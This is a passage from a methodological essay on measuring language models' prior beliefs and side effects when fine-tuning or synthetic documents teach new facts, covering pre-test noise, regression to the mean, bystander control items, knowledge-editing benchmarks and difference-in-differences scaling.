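*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* keeps only the two extreme categories, HighlyKnown and Unknown, with 8,000 training facts from each. One of its experiments is a good test of these labels. When the researchers updated only the model's attention layers, accuracy was 94.6% on the HighlyKnown training facts and 1.0% on the Unknown ones. If many of the Unknown facts had already been in the weights, a model that had learned the question format should have started to answer them. Updating all the layers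 raised accuracy on the Unknown facts to 94.6%, so the training data could teach them. Dropping the middle categories makes this comparison clear but leaves out the facts for which prior belief and learning are hardest to tell apart.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, test whether the base model already knows each claim in long answers, so that they can remove the unfamiliar ones before training. A second language model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. They require support from two questions in case one gives the answer away, and they allow some contradictions because questions can be vague. By this rule, Qwen3-4B already knew 79.4% of the factual claims in a set of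 crowd-written conversations.

How often the rule counts a weakly believed claim as known depends on the answers that don't support it. Suppose each answer independently has a 20% chance of supporting the claim. The rule counts the claim as known 59% of the time if the other answers are all irrelevant, but less than 0.1% of the time if they all contradict it. The belief rate is the same in both cases, and it isn't obvious that a researcher should treat them the same way.

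Becker and colleagues chose questions over token probabilities because probabilities are sensitive to phrasing and to where a claim comes in the text. In their main experiment, they fact-checked what the trained models wrote about 500 real-world entities. The evidence supported 84.2% of claims after filtering by questions, 81.2% after filtering by probabilities and 76.6% with no filtering. This is some evidence that questions measure the prior better. But the model trained after filtering by questions also refused more often and made fewer supported claims in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well each method measures the prior.

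Some researchers check only the average prior. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* reports low scores before fine-tuning, 3.8% to 6.0%, averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each of two parts of STaRK, a collection of knowledge bases. Larger models usually know more obscure facts, but here they did no better than smaller ones, which suggests that many of the right answers were lucky guesses.

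A low average doesn't show that every fact is new. In runs that taught a model only the facts behind a single question, the researchers also discarded any fact the base model already got right. They did not do this in the runs that taught 1,000 facts at once, so the base model could probably already get roughly 40 to 60 of them right. This matters little there, because the trained models recalled at least 97% of the facts, but it would be a serious problem for an experiment with a gain of 5 percentage points.

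The two kinds of run also used different scoring rules. In the single-question runs, an output counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, while in the 1,000-fact runs it had to match exactly. A lenient rule is safer for a pre-test that discards known facts, because its mistakes mostly remove some usable items. On the final test, the same rule can overstate how much the model has learned.

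### How many answers are enough

A claim that scores zero before training can still have a substantial prior. If a model affirms a claim in 20% of its answers, the chance that none of five independent answers affirms it is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. For twenty answers, it is $0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$. The table gives the chance of no affirmations for several true affirmation rates.

| True belief rate | 5 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
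|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A model can score zero out of five even if its belief rate is high. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the highest rate $p$ that would still produce no affirmations in $n$ answers 5% of the time. This rate is 45% for five answers, 14% for twenty and 3% for a hundred. A researcher who wants to say that a model practically never affirmed a claim before training needs at least a hundred answers, and probably more.

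The calculation assumes that every answer has the same chance of affirming the claim, which is false if the wording matters. Suppose the model affirms a claim in 80% of its answers to one wording and never in its answers to three others. The average belief rate is still 20%. But a researcher who picks one of the four wordings at random and samples twenty answers has a 75% chance of seeing no affirmations, far more than the 1% in the table. With five answers to each wording, the chance falls to $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. For a fixed number of answers, using more wordings is usually better than sampling more answers to one wording.

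### Choosing items by a noisy pre-test

Researchers who want facts that are new to the model often test a large pool of claims and train on the ones the model never affirms. Selecting claims this way can produce an apparent gain even when training has no effect.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 claims and the model affirms each of them in 20% of its answers. The researchers sample five answers per claim and keep only the claims with no affirmations. About 328 claims survive, and their pre-test score is 0% because the researchers selected them that way. If the researchers ask the unchanged model about these claims again, it will affirm them about 20% of the time. If they had fine-tuned the model on unrelated text between the two tests, they would have measured a gain of about 20 percentage points.

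This is regression to the mean. Items that someone selects for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average the next time, because luck was part of what made the first score extreme. The effect is smaller when priors vary, since the claims with no affirmations are then more likely to have low priors. If the belief rates in the pool follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), the claims that score zero out of $n$ have a true average of

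$$\frac{a}{a + b + n}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, the pool still averages 20%, but most claims are below that. Selecting claims that score zero out of five leaves a true average of 10%, and selecting those that score zero out of twenty leaves 4%. A longer pre-test therefore shrinks the false gain without removing it. It also leaves fewer claims to work with, about 167 of the 1,000 compared with 444 for the shorter test.

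A second, independent pre-test removes the false gain. The researchers fix their list of claims after the first pre-test, sample new answers from the unchanged model, and use the new score as the baseline. In the simple example, the second pre-test and the final test both give about 20%, so the measured gain is about zero. With only five answers per claim, each claim's score is still noisy, but the average over 328 claims is accurate to within a couple of points because luck on the second pre-test did not affect which claims were chosen.

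A second pre-test only works if the researchers don't change the list of claims afterward. If they drop the claims that the model affirms on it, they are again selecting on chance and need a third pre-test. The second pre-test also needs new answers, because greedy decoding with the same prompt mostly repeats the first result, including anything misleading about it. It should use the same wordings as the final test, because otherwise a difference in difficulty between wordings could look like learning.

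Selection can mislead in the opposite direction in studies of forgetting. Dutta and colleagues had 115 cases in which a model had answered both wordings correctly before the conversational pressure began. When they later asked the same models again in a fresh conversation, the models answered the original question correctly in 108 cases and another wording correctly in 101. Sampling luck can't be the whole reason, since the temperature was zero and the repeated requests were not exact copies of the first ones. If someone had fine-tuned the models in between and compared 101 with 115, they would have concluded that the models had forgotten 14 facts.

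## Bystander items and what they control for

Bystander items can reveal side effects of training that even a perfect measurement of the prior would miss. Besides teaching the model how the Orsholm vote went, the articles may have made it more likely to say yes or damaged what it knew before.

### Four side effects

Unrelated yes/no questions can reveal a general shift towards "yes", but only if the right answer to some of them is no. Suppose yes is the right answer to half the questions, and a model says yes to 60% of those and 40% of the rest. After training, it says yes to 80% and 60%. Its accuracy is 60% both times, because it lost as much on one half as it gained on the other. If the researchers had used only questions where yes is right, they would have seen accuracy rise by 20 points. They should therefore count how often the model says yes as well as how often it is right.

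Questions that test for spillover should be close to the target, and the trained answer should be wrong for them. If Fellbrook also turned down its stadium, a model that says "turned down" for every town will get the Fellbrook question right.

To detect damage to old knowledge, researchers need questions that the model reliably answered correctly before training. Training can't remove knowledge that the model lacked, and a drop in a score that came from guessing is weak evidence of damage.

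Almost any fine-tuning causes some drift, such as shorter answers or fewer refusals. Questions that the model can't answer before or after training help detect this drift, because a change in its willingness to answer them can't come from new knowledge. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a forum post, reports a test like this. The researchers taught the model a new fact by SDF and asked it about other facts it had not been trained on. It became more confident in its answers but no more accurate. To find out whether any training on documents would have done this, researchers also need to ask a sham-trained model the same questions.

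A bystander question that detects one problem is often useless for detecting another. "What is the capital of France?" would reveal severe damage to the model, but it probably wouldn't reveal spillover from fine-tuning on a casino vote, and it can't reveal a bias towards yes because it isn't a yes-or-no question.

### From unrelated facts to the same subject

In knowledge editing, control questions have become more similar to the edited fact over time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues first tested their editing method, ROME, on zsRE, an existing benchmark that pairs each edited fact with one unrelated fact. They then introduced CounterFact, a harder benchmark whose control questions ask about the same relation for a different subject. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives the example of Marseille as a neighbour of Paris, since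 both are in France.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes an edit that makes a model give English as the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress. The neighbourhood prompts ask about other people whose mother tongue was French, such as Montesquieu. The Neighborhood Score is the share of these prompts where the edited model still gives "French" a higher probability than "English". This is a good test for spillover because an edit that replaces "French" with "English" for everyone will fail it.

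Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showed that CounterFact's neighbourhood test was still too easy. Their version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the Neighborhood Scores for the model GPT-J. ROME edits one layer of the model, and MEMIT edits several.

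| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning of one layer | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, perhaps because models tend to repeat words they have just read. The edited models should therefore be compared with its score of 0.63, not with a perfect score. ROME and constrained fine-tuning both score 4 points below the unedited model on the old test, so a researcher using only that test would have ranked them equal. On CounterFact+, ROME scores 30 points below the unedited model and constrained fine-tuning scores 9 below.

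ROME looks up the new fact by a key that it computes from the subject's name, so it makes sense that mentioning the name would trigger the edit. In one example, the researchers edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt also mentioned the Louvre, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Obama's birthplace is unrelated to the Louvre, so how far a bystander item is from the edited fact depends on the whole prompt, not only on the question.

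The Neighborhood Score compares only two answers, which means it can miss other changes. The Louvre edit also made "Vatican" more probable, for example. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a measure that covers every possible next token $w$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_{w} P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

where $P$ is the unedited model's probability and $P^*$ the edited model's. It is zero if nothing changed. It needs no answer key, so researchers can use it on questions with no right answer, but it doesn't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one.

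The remaining option is to keep the subject and change the attribute, for example by asking about Darrieux's occupation. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) added such a test to CounterFact. The researchers sorted CounterFact's subjects into people, places, organisations and products, then handwrote prompts for each category using relations the dataset doesn't contain. An edit keyed to a name seems especially likely to affect the subject's other attributes. Meng and colleagues had anticipated this problem, and ROME penalises changes to the model's completions of prompts like "Danielle Darrieux is a". Same-subject items are harder to find for SDF, because thousands of documents about a person will cover most of the attributes a tester would think to ask about.

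### When a question stops being a bystander

If Darrieux's mother tongue had been English, she would presumably have spoken English with her parents. A model that has learned the new fact should also change its answer about which language she spoke with them, so that question tests a consequence of the fact. Counting such questions as bystander items would reward models for learning a fact superficially.

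In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained small models on about 40,000 synthetic facts, edited single facts, and asked two-step questions that depended on them. Models with a separate memory store gave the answer that the new fact implied in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the training run. An ordinary transformer did so in at most 3%, even though every direct edit had succeeded. Niu rightly scored these changes as wanted. If they had counted as damage to bystanders, the ordinary transformer would have looked much better than the memory models, because it changed at most a third of its two-step answers in any run, while they changed more than 80%.

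One way to decide whether a question is a bystander item is to imagine a well-informed reader who believes everything in the training documents. If the documents give her no reason to change her answer, the question is a bystander item. This test works for most questions, but some are harder to classify.

Suppose the town next to Orsholm also voted on a casino in 2025, and none of the articles mention it. A reader who learns that Orsholm voted no might lower her estimate of a yes next door from 50% to 45%. A question about the neighboring town's vote is therefore not quite a bystander item. A 5-point fall in the model's answer would be reasonable, though a 40-point fall would be mostly spillover. Researchers can use the question to look for large errors, but a question about a stadium vote in a distant town is better for estimating what would have happened without the fact.

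Bystander items are even harder to choose for the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which Wang and colleagues used. One candidate is the question of whether the force between two electric charges falls with the square of the distance. It concerns another force, and the documents may never mention electricity. But a common explanation for both inverse square laws is that the influence spreads over a sphere, whose area grows with the square of its radius. A reader who accepts the inverse cube law for gravity has to give up that explanation or start to doubt the law for electricity. If the model's answer changes, the researcher can't tell whether it reasoned its way there or confused the two laws. The question is therefore a bad bystander item, even though it has the same form as the one about Montesquieu, whose mother tongue has nothing to do with Darrieux's. General claims have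 more consequences than claims about one person, so they leave fewer close bystanders to choose from.

### Facts the model already knew well

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* has the clearest test for damage. It uses well-known facts that are held out from training but share their relations with the training facts. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of known and unknown facts, accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. In another run without the unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96%. This second run was needed to show that the drop came from training on the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

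The timing of the measurements also matters. When the researchers trained the same model on 15,000 general instruction-following examples, held-out accuracy began at 82.0% and ended at 79.5%, a loss of 2.5 points. The loss was 7.4 points when measured from 86.9%, the highest accuracy that any of their runs reached. Learning to answer in the right format had raised the score before the damage lowered it, so comparing only the start and the end missed most of the damage.

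### Belief in names the documents never mention

Synthetic documents often describe invented companies and people. Ideally, a model trained on them would treat these as real without becoming more credulous about everything else. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested this with 146 names unrelated to their documents. Fifty are real, such as Marie Curie and penicillin. Another 49 come from well-known fiction, such as Harry Potter and the Tyrell Corporation, and the other 47 are made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs and the substance tavoxidine. The researchers searched the web for each made-up name to check that it was not in use. They kept a real name only if the model, before training on the documents, gave it more than a 50% probability of being real, and kept a fictional or made-up name only if the probability was below 50%. These probabilities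 were averaged over several wordings and system prompts.

The test has the model complete prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". After SDF trained Qwen3-14B on documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI assistant, the average probability of "real" for these targets rose from 25% to 95%. But the average for the made-up bystander names also rose, to 59%. It was at most 13% before training, since the real names then averaged 87 points higher and no probability can exceed 100%. The Tyrell Corporation went from 3% to 53%, and Harry Potter from 1% to 55%.

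The bystander names show that much of the 70-point rise could be a general leaning towards "real" rather than a belief about one company. Nutter and colleagues call the shrinking gap between real names and the others "reality drift". The real names alone could not have revealed it, since the model already put them near the top of the scale. The test has a weakness, because for most wordings the two endings together typically had less than 5% of the total probability. The researchers therefore also sampled full replies, and after SDF these still showed a narrower gap than in the untrained model.

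The drift depends heavily on how the researchers apply the documents. When they trained an adapter on the pretrained model and then added it to the finished chat model, which they call grafting, belief in the targets reached 98% but belief in the made-up names reached only 23%. When they mixed the documents into training before the chat stage, belief in made-up names ended only 5 points above that of a control model, which got ordinary web text of the same length instead. Putting a marker tag in front of each document in ordinary SDF cut belief in made-up names from 59% to 28%, but also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to instil.

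### Asking the same question of another persona

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* keeps the question the same and varies which persona is supposed to answer it. The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 documents in which Qwen holds a false belief, for example that the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase doesn't need lipoic acid. The documents make clear that the belief is false. The researchers then asked the model about lipoic acid with several system prompts that told it that it was Qwen, with one that told it that it was Claude, and with no system prompt.

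The other personas serve as a control. If every persona asserts the false claim, the model's own belief has probably changed, but if only Qwen does, the model may be imitating an error it expects Qwen to make. The Qwen prompts did produce the false claim more often, though the researchers point out that the model may be treating the prompt as an instruction to act like Qwen. Because the documents deny the claim, the question put to Claude isn't strictly a bystander item, but it serves a similar purpose and avoids having to find a second question that is equally hard.

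The control failed when the false belief was that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The Claude persona asserted this as often as the Qwen personas did. The post notes that this is a famous misconception, which the model must have seen in pretraining. The model may already have leaned towards it under every persona, or the documents may have strengthened it under all of them. Scores taken under each system prompt before training would help distinguish between these explanations.

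### Questions with different starting points

The control questions that Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used in *Latent Introspection* are a good example for fine-tuning studies, though their study involved no fine-tuning. They added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations during an earlier turn of a conversation, then asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. In the best case, the injection raised the probability of "yes" by 39.1 percentage points. To check that the injection didn't push every answer towards yes, they asked 34 other questions.

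| Type of question | Number | Example | "Yes" without injection | Largest shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly no | 16 | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Near 0% | Under 0.2 |
| Clearly yes | 8 | Is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen? | Near 100% | Under 0.2 |
| No settled answer | 6 | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | Near 50% | 8.0 |
| Often misunderstood | 4 | Do snakes have eyelids? | Unreliable | 25.8 |

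If Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had asked only the 24 clear questions, the injection would have seemed to affect almost nothing except the answer to the question about injection. Answers to the often misunderstood questions moved much more, and under several prompts they moved more than the answer about injection did. The researchers accept that these controls can't establish introspection by themselves. Their stronger evidence is that the model could often identify which of nine concepts they had injected. They also tried injecting random noise of the same strength as the concept vector, and it hardly changed the answers. This control serves much the same purpose as a sham-trained model.

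A fine-tuning study could use this design by choosing bystander items that start near 0%, 50% and 100%, along with some that the model often gets wrong, since an answer the model gives with high confidence may barely change. It should probably use more than four or six of the uncertain kinds, because one odd question can change the average a lot.

### How near a bystander should be

Niu's memory models store facts in 128 separate parts, so we can see which facts share a part with the edited fact. Niu grouped these facts by how similar the model's internal state was to its state for the edited fact, measured by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. An edit changed the answer for about 5% of the facts with a similarity below 0.2, 21% of those between 0.2 and 0.4, and 50% of those between 0.4 and 0.6. It changed the answer for between 0.1% and 1.5% of randomly chosen unrelated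 facts. Testing only random facts would therefore have shown almost no spillover, even though the edits changed half of the answers in the most similar group. These were small models trained on synthetic data, and Niu doesn't claim that the result applies to ordinary language models.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* found a similar pattern in a pretrained language model. The researchers taught it 10,000 invented places, each assigned to a real country, and varied how closely the places' names resembled those of real cities. Some invented names were random identifiers, and others combined parts of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. As the average similarity to real cities rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, the loss on held-out facts rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3. With a million invented places, the loss was 39 points for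 the city-like names and at most 4 for the identifiers.

The paper explains this with a simplified model of memory. One training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, changes the score of a possible answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, each $u$ is the output vector of an answer, $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and each $k$ is the internal representation of a subject. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece in proportion to the overlap between the representations of Bergadena and Milan. An identifier's representation overlaps much less with Milan's, so teaching the model the same fact about an identifier pushes its answer for Milan less.

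No similarity value is safe in general. The lowest value in this experiment, 0.45, would fall in Niu's highest group. Researchers can still measure similarity in their own model before training and rank candidate items by it, since the ranking in this experiment predicted which names would cause the most forgetting.

Close items are best for finding spillover, but because they pick it up, they can be bad estimates of what would have happened without the fact. Suppose training raises belief in the Orsholm result by 40 points, and raises the same answer by 15 points for votes in similar towns and by 5 for unrelated questions. Subtracting the unrelated questions leaves 35 points, and subtracting the similar towns leaves 25. If the extra 10 points for the similar towns spilled over from the Orsholm fact, subtracting them removes part of the effect the team wants to measure, and 35 is the better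 estimate. If the articles would have taught the model to expect rejections even without the Orsholm result, 25 is better. A sham-trained model can help decide between the two. If its answers about similar towns also rise by 15 points, the Orsholm fact wasn't needed for that rise.

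## When the bystander's own prior misleads

In another version of the Orsholm experiment, the team forgets to test the model before training. Afterwards, the model says that Orsholm rejected its casino in 90% of its answers about Orsholm, and that Fellbrook rejected its stadium in 85% of its answers about Fellbrook. No article mentions Fellbrook, so the team suspects spillover. Then someone tests the original model and finds that it already gave the Fellbrook answer 84% of the time, but the Orsholm answer only 12% of the time. Training raised the Orsholm score by 78 percentage points and the Fellbrook score by 1, so there was almost no spillover.

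A second team's model scores 90% on its target items and 10% on its bystander items after fine-tuning. It scored 88% and 9% before, so training barely changed either score. The final scores alone would look like very specific learning.

Write $T$ for the target score and $B$ for the bystander score, with 0 for before training and 1 for after. The gap that both teams looked at is

$$T_1 - B_1 = (T_0 - B_0) + \big[(T_1 - T_0) - (B_1 - B_0)\big]$$

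Only the part in square brackets depends on training. The equation is 5 = −72 + 77 for the first team and 80 = 79 + 1 for the second. A comparison made only after training is safe if the two priors are equal, but the only way to know whether they are equal is to measure them.

### Equal pushes produce unequal changes

Measuring both items before and after training removes these two errors, but another one remains. When a model chooses between "yes" and "no", it gives each word a score, and the log-odds of "yes" is the difference between the two scores. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 to the score of "yes" on every question, regardless of content. Then for every question, with $p$ the probability of "yes" before and $p'$ the probability after,

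$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + 1$$

This multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A question that starts at 50% (odds of 1) rises to 73% (odds of 2.72). One that starts at 95% (odds of 19) rises to 98% (odds of 51.6), and one that starts at 5% rises to 12.5%.

Suppose the target item starts at 50% and the bystander at 95%. The target gains 23 points and the bystander gains 3, so subtracting the bystander's gain from the target's gives 20 points of apparent learning. The model learned nothing about the target fact, because both items received the same push. If the target had started at 95% and the bystander at 50%, the same calculation would have given −20 points, wrongly suggesting that the documents had made the model less likely to believe their claim.

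Comparing changes in log-odds instead of percentage points gives the right answer here, 1 − 1 = 0. It gives the wrong answer if, for example, training makes the model say "yes" a tenth of the time regardless of the question and otherwise answer as before.

| Before training | After a push of +1 in log-odds | After a blanket "yes" in 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
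| 95% | 98.1% | 95.5% |

The blanket habit raises the log-odds by 1.17 for the item that starts at 5%, by 0.20 for the one at 50% and by 0.11 for the one at 95%. A researcher who trusted log-odds would therefore mistake the habit for learning in any target with a low prior. For this habit, all three items move equally when the change is measured as a share of the remaining distance to 100%, since each covers a tenth of it. So the right scale depends on what training did to the model, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

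Two sets of bystander items with the same average belief rate can respond differently to the same push. In a set that averages 50%, every question might start at 50%, or half might start at 99% and half at 1%. A push of +1 in log-odds raises the first set's average to 73% but the second's to only 51%. It is therefore better to calculate log-odds for each question before averaging, and to report how widely the priors are spread.

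### The assumption that fails

Subtracting the bystander's change from the target's assumes that both scores would have changed by the same amount if fine-tuning had not included the fact. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. In the example with the uniform push, it is true in log-odds but false in percentage points.

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that if parallel trends hold for an outcome, they will generally not hold for its logarithm. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) found that the choice of scale doesn't matter in essentially three cases: chance decided who received the treatment, the outcomes would have stayed the same without it, or the population is a mixture of these two kinds.

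To meet the first condition in a fine-tuning study, a team would write, say, 200 claims of the same kind and choose half at random to include in the documents. The two halves would then have similar priors, and the rest of the training would affect them similarly, so the choice of scale wouldn't matter. The second condition would require that training changed nothing apart from the effect of the fact, which is unlikely with thousands of documents. Roth and Sant'Anna point out that the double comparison isn't needed in either case, because a single comparison is enough, between groups in the first and over time in the second. A team with only one target fact can't randomise, so it has to argue for a particular scale.

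The problem remains with yes/no answers. Roth and Sant'Anna show that for an outcome with only two values, parallel trends on one scale imply parallel trends on all of them, but their result is about relabelling individual answers, for example as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1. It doesn't cover log-odds, which transform the probability of an answer, because that probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

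The data can sometimes show that a scale is wrong. Roth and Sant'Anna compared US states that raised their minimum wage with states that didn't. With 2007 as the starting year, parallel trends implied that, without the increase, a negative number of people would have earned between about $5 and $7 an hour in the states that raised it. This happened because low-wage employment fell by more in the comparison states than its starting level in the states that raised the minimum wage. An equivalent check for fine-tuning takes a few seconds. If bystander items rose from 50% to 73% and the target's prior was 95%, parallel trends in percentage points imply that the target would have reached 118% without training on the fact. Roth and Sant'Anna warn that passing their test proves little, and the same is true here, because a wrong scale can also give possible numbers.

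### Floors and ceilings

A bystander item that the model affirms 99% of the time can't rise by more than 1 percentage point. If training makes the model affirm every item more often, this item will barely show the change, and the researcher will attribute all of the target's gain to learning the fact. An item near zero will likewise barely show a general decrease. Such extreme starting points are probably one reason answers to the clear questions in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' concept-injection study hardly changed.

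A high prior also limits how much a target can gain. A target with a prior of 88% can gain at most 12 points, so a method that teaches it perfectly will look weaker than one that raises another target from 10% to 40%.

Converting to log-odds doesn't remove the problem if the scores come from sampled answers. A rise from 99% to 99.9% is 2.3 in log-odds, more than twice the push in the earlier example, but a researcher who draws 20 answers will probably see 20 affirmations both times. The log-odds of 20 out of 20 is infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to both the affirmative and negative counts, which gives a log-odds of 3.7 for 20 out of 20 and 5.3 for 100 out of 100, but that difference comes only from the sample sizes. For items near 0% or 100%, reading the model's probabilities directly or replacing the items is better.

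### Matching bystanders to targets

One remedy is to choose bystander items with the same priors as the targets. If both start at 50%, both go to 73% after the push and to 55% after the blanket habit, so the researcher doesn't have to know which of the two happened. The claim that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, has a prior near zero, so good bystanders for it are other false claims that the documents don't address. Well-known truths would be a poor match because their priors are already near 100% and can hardly rise.

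The main danger is regression to the mean, which arises here because some items match only by luck. Suppose the belief rates of the candidate targets follow a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1, which averages 80%, and those of the candidate bystanders follow one with parameters 1 and 4, which averages 20%. The researchers draw ten answers per item and keep every item with exactly five affirmations. Both groups now score 50%, but their true averages are

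$$\frac{4+5}{5+10} = 60\% \qquad \frac{1+5}{5+10} = 40\%$$

for the targets and the bystanders. If the researchers test the items again without training the model at all, they will measure a learning effect of 20 points. With a hundred answers per item and fifty affirmations, the true averages are 51.4% and 48.6%, and the false effect is less than 3 points.

Researchers who study schools and health care have argued about this for years. Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, examine an earlier finding that maths scores fall after a school loses its principal. Schools that lose their principal were often declining already, so the earlier researchers had matched them with other schools that had similar past scores. Ham and Miratrix suppose that each unit has a hidden trait that influences its score. For fine-tuning, this could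 be how plausible the model finds a claim. In the simplest version of their model, with no other traits, the two biases work out as

$$\text{without matching: } (\beta_1 - \beta_0)\,\delta \qquad \text{with matching: } \beta_1 (1 - r)\,\delta$$

$\delta$ is the difference in the hidden trait between the groups, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ measure how strongly the trait affects the earlier and later scores, respectively. The reliability $r$ is the share of the variation in the earlier scores that comes from the trait rather than from noise.

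Suppose plausibility creates a 40-point gap between targets and bystanders before training, and would create a 50-point gap after training even if the documents left out the fact. Without matching, the bias is 10 points. In the example with the two Beta distributions, the reliability is 10/15 ≈ 0.67 with ten answers and 100/105 ≈ 0.95 with a hundred. Matching on ten answers would raise the bias to about 17 points, and matching on a hundred would cut it to about 2. Matching reduces the bias only when the reliability is above 0.8.

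*Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020) advises against matching on earlier outcomes, because of regression to the mean. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* argues that such matching reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. Ham and Miratrix conclude that matching probably helped in their study of school principals. The objection is weaker for language models, because a school has only one maths score per year, whereas a researcher can question an unchanged model thousands of times, in many wordings, and bring the reliability of the measurement close to 1.

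The harder limit is that two items can have the same prior for different reasons. A model may affirm a claim about an unknown town half the time because it is guessing, and affirm another claim half the time because it knows the fact but half of the wordings fail to elicit it. The same training could easily move these two items by very different amounts. Several experiments suggest what factors besides an item's prior affect how far it moves.

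### Surprising facts spread further

The prior of the trained fact affects what happens to other answers. For *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) built Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts that each end in one of twelve keywords. The keywords are colours, places, jobs and foods, such as vermilion, Tajikistan, electrician and haggis. Each keyword has 110 texts, which range from plain true facts to invented stories and randomly shuffled words. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data, and then tested whether the keyword appeared where it didn't belong.

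It often did. After a model had read that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion, it also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and measure it by the average over a set of test prompts $X_T$ on the same theme:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{X_T}\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_T)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_T)}\right]$$

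Of eight measurements available before training, including the length of the text and the model's overall loss on it, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword at its place in the training text. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that. The relation held in models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. It appeared after as few as three presentations of a text, even when they were 20 batches apart. Prompts on other themes, such as jobs after a text about a colour, showed much less priming but still some.

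The keyword probability is the prior of the trained text. The bystander prior, $P_{\text{before}}$, also affects the score because it is the denominator in the formula. A keyword that goes from 0.1% to 10% scores 100, while one that goes from 20% to 40% scores 2, although the second change is twice as large in percentage points. A keyword that starts at 20% can't score above 5, so different keywords are hard to compare. The bystander prior can't explain the main result, however, because Sun and colleagues also found the relation among the 110 texts for a single keyword. Those texts share the same test prompts and starting model, so $P_{\text{before}}$ is the same for all of them.

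One natural explanation is that a surprising text requires a larger change to the model. Raising a probability from 0.00001 to 0.9 increases its log-odds by 13.7, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increases them by 4.4, and some of the larger change may carry over to similar prompts. Sun and colleagues tested a version of this by tracking memorisation and priming over the first five training steps. The two rose together in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they still don't understand the mechanism.

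The researchers have better evidence that the keyword's probability affects priming and doesn't just correlate with it. For each keyword, they took the four texts that had caused the most priming and rewrote them so that related words came before the keyword. For example, a text that called a ripe banana vermilion now first described it as bright red-orange. The keyword became much less surprising, and priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. Because the researchers chose the most extreme texts, some of the fall might have happened anyway through regression to the mean. But they also tried ordinary rewrites and adding consequences of the story, and the rewrites with related words reduced priming the most. Regression to the mean alone would not explain that difference.

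The same bystander items can therefore move by different amounts with different targets. If a team tests SDF on a plausible claim and an absurd one, using the same bystander questions on the same theme, the bystanders will probably move more with the absurd claim, even though their priors are identical. A team that subtracts the bystanders' change from each result will then subtract more for the absurd claim, and may conclude that absurd claims are harder to teach than they are.

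### Facts with popular answers

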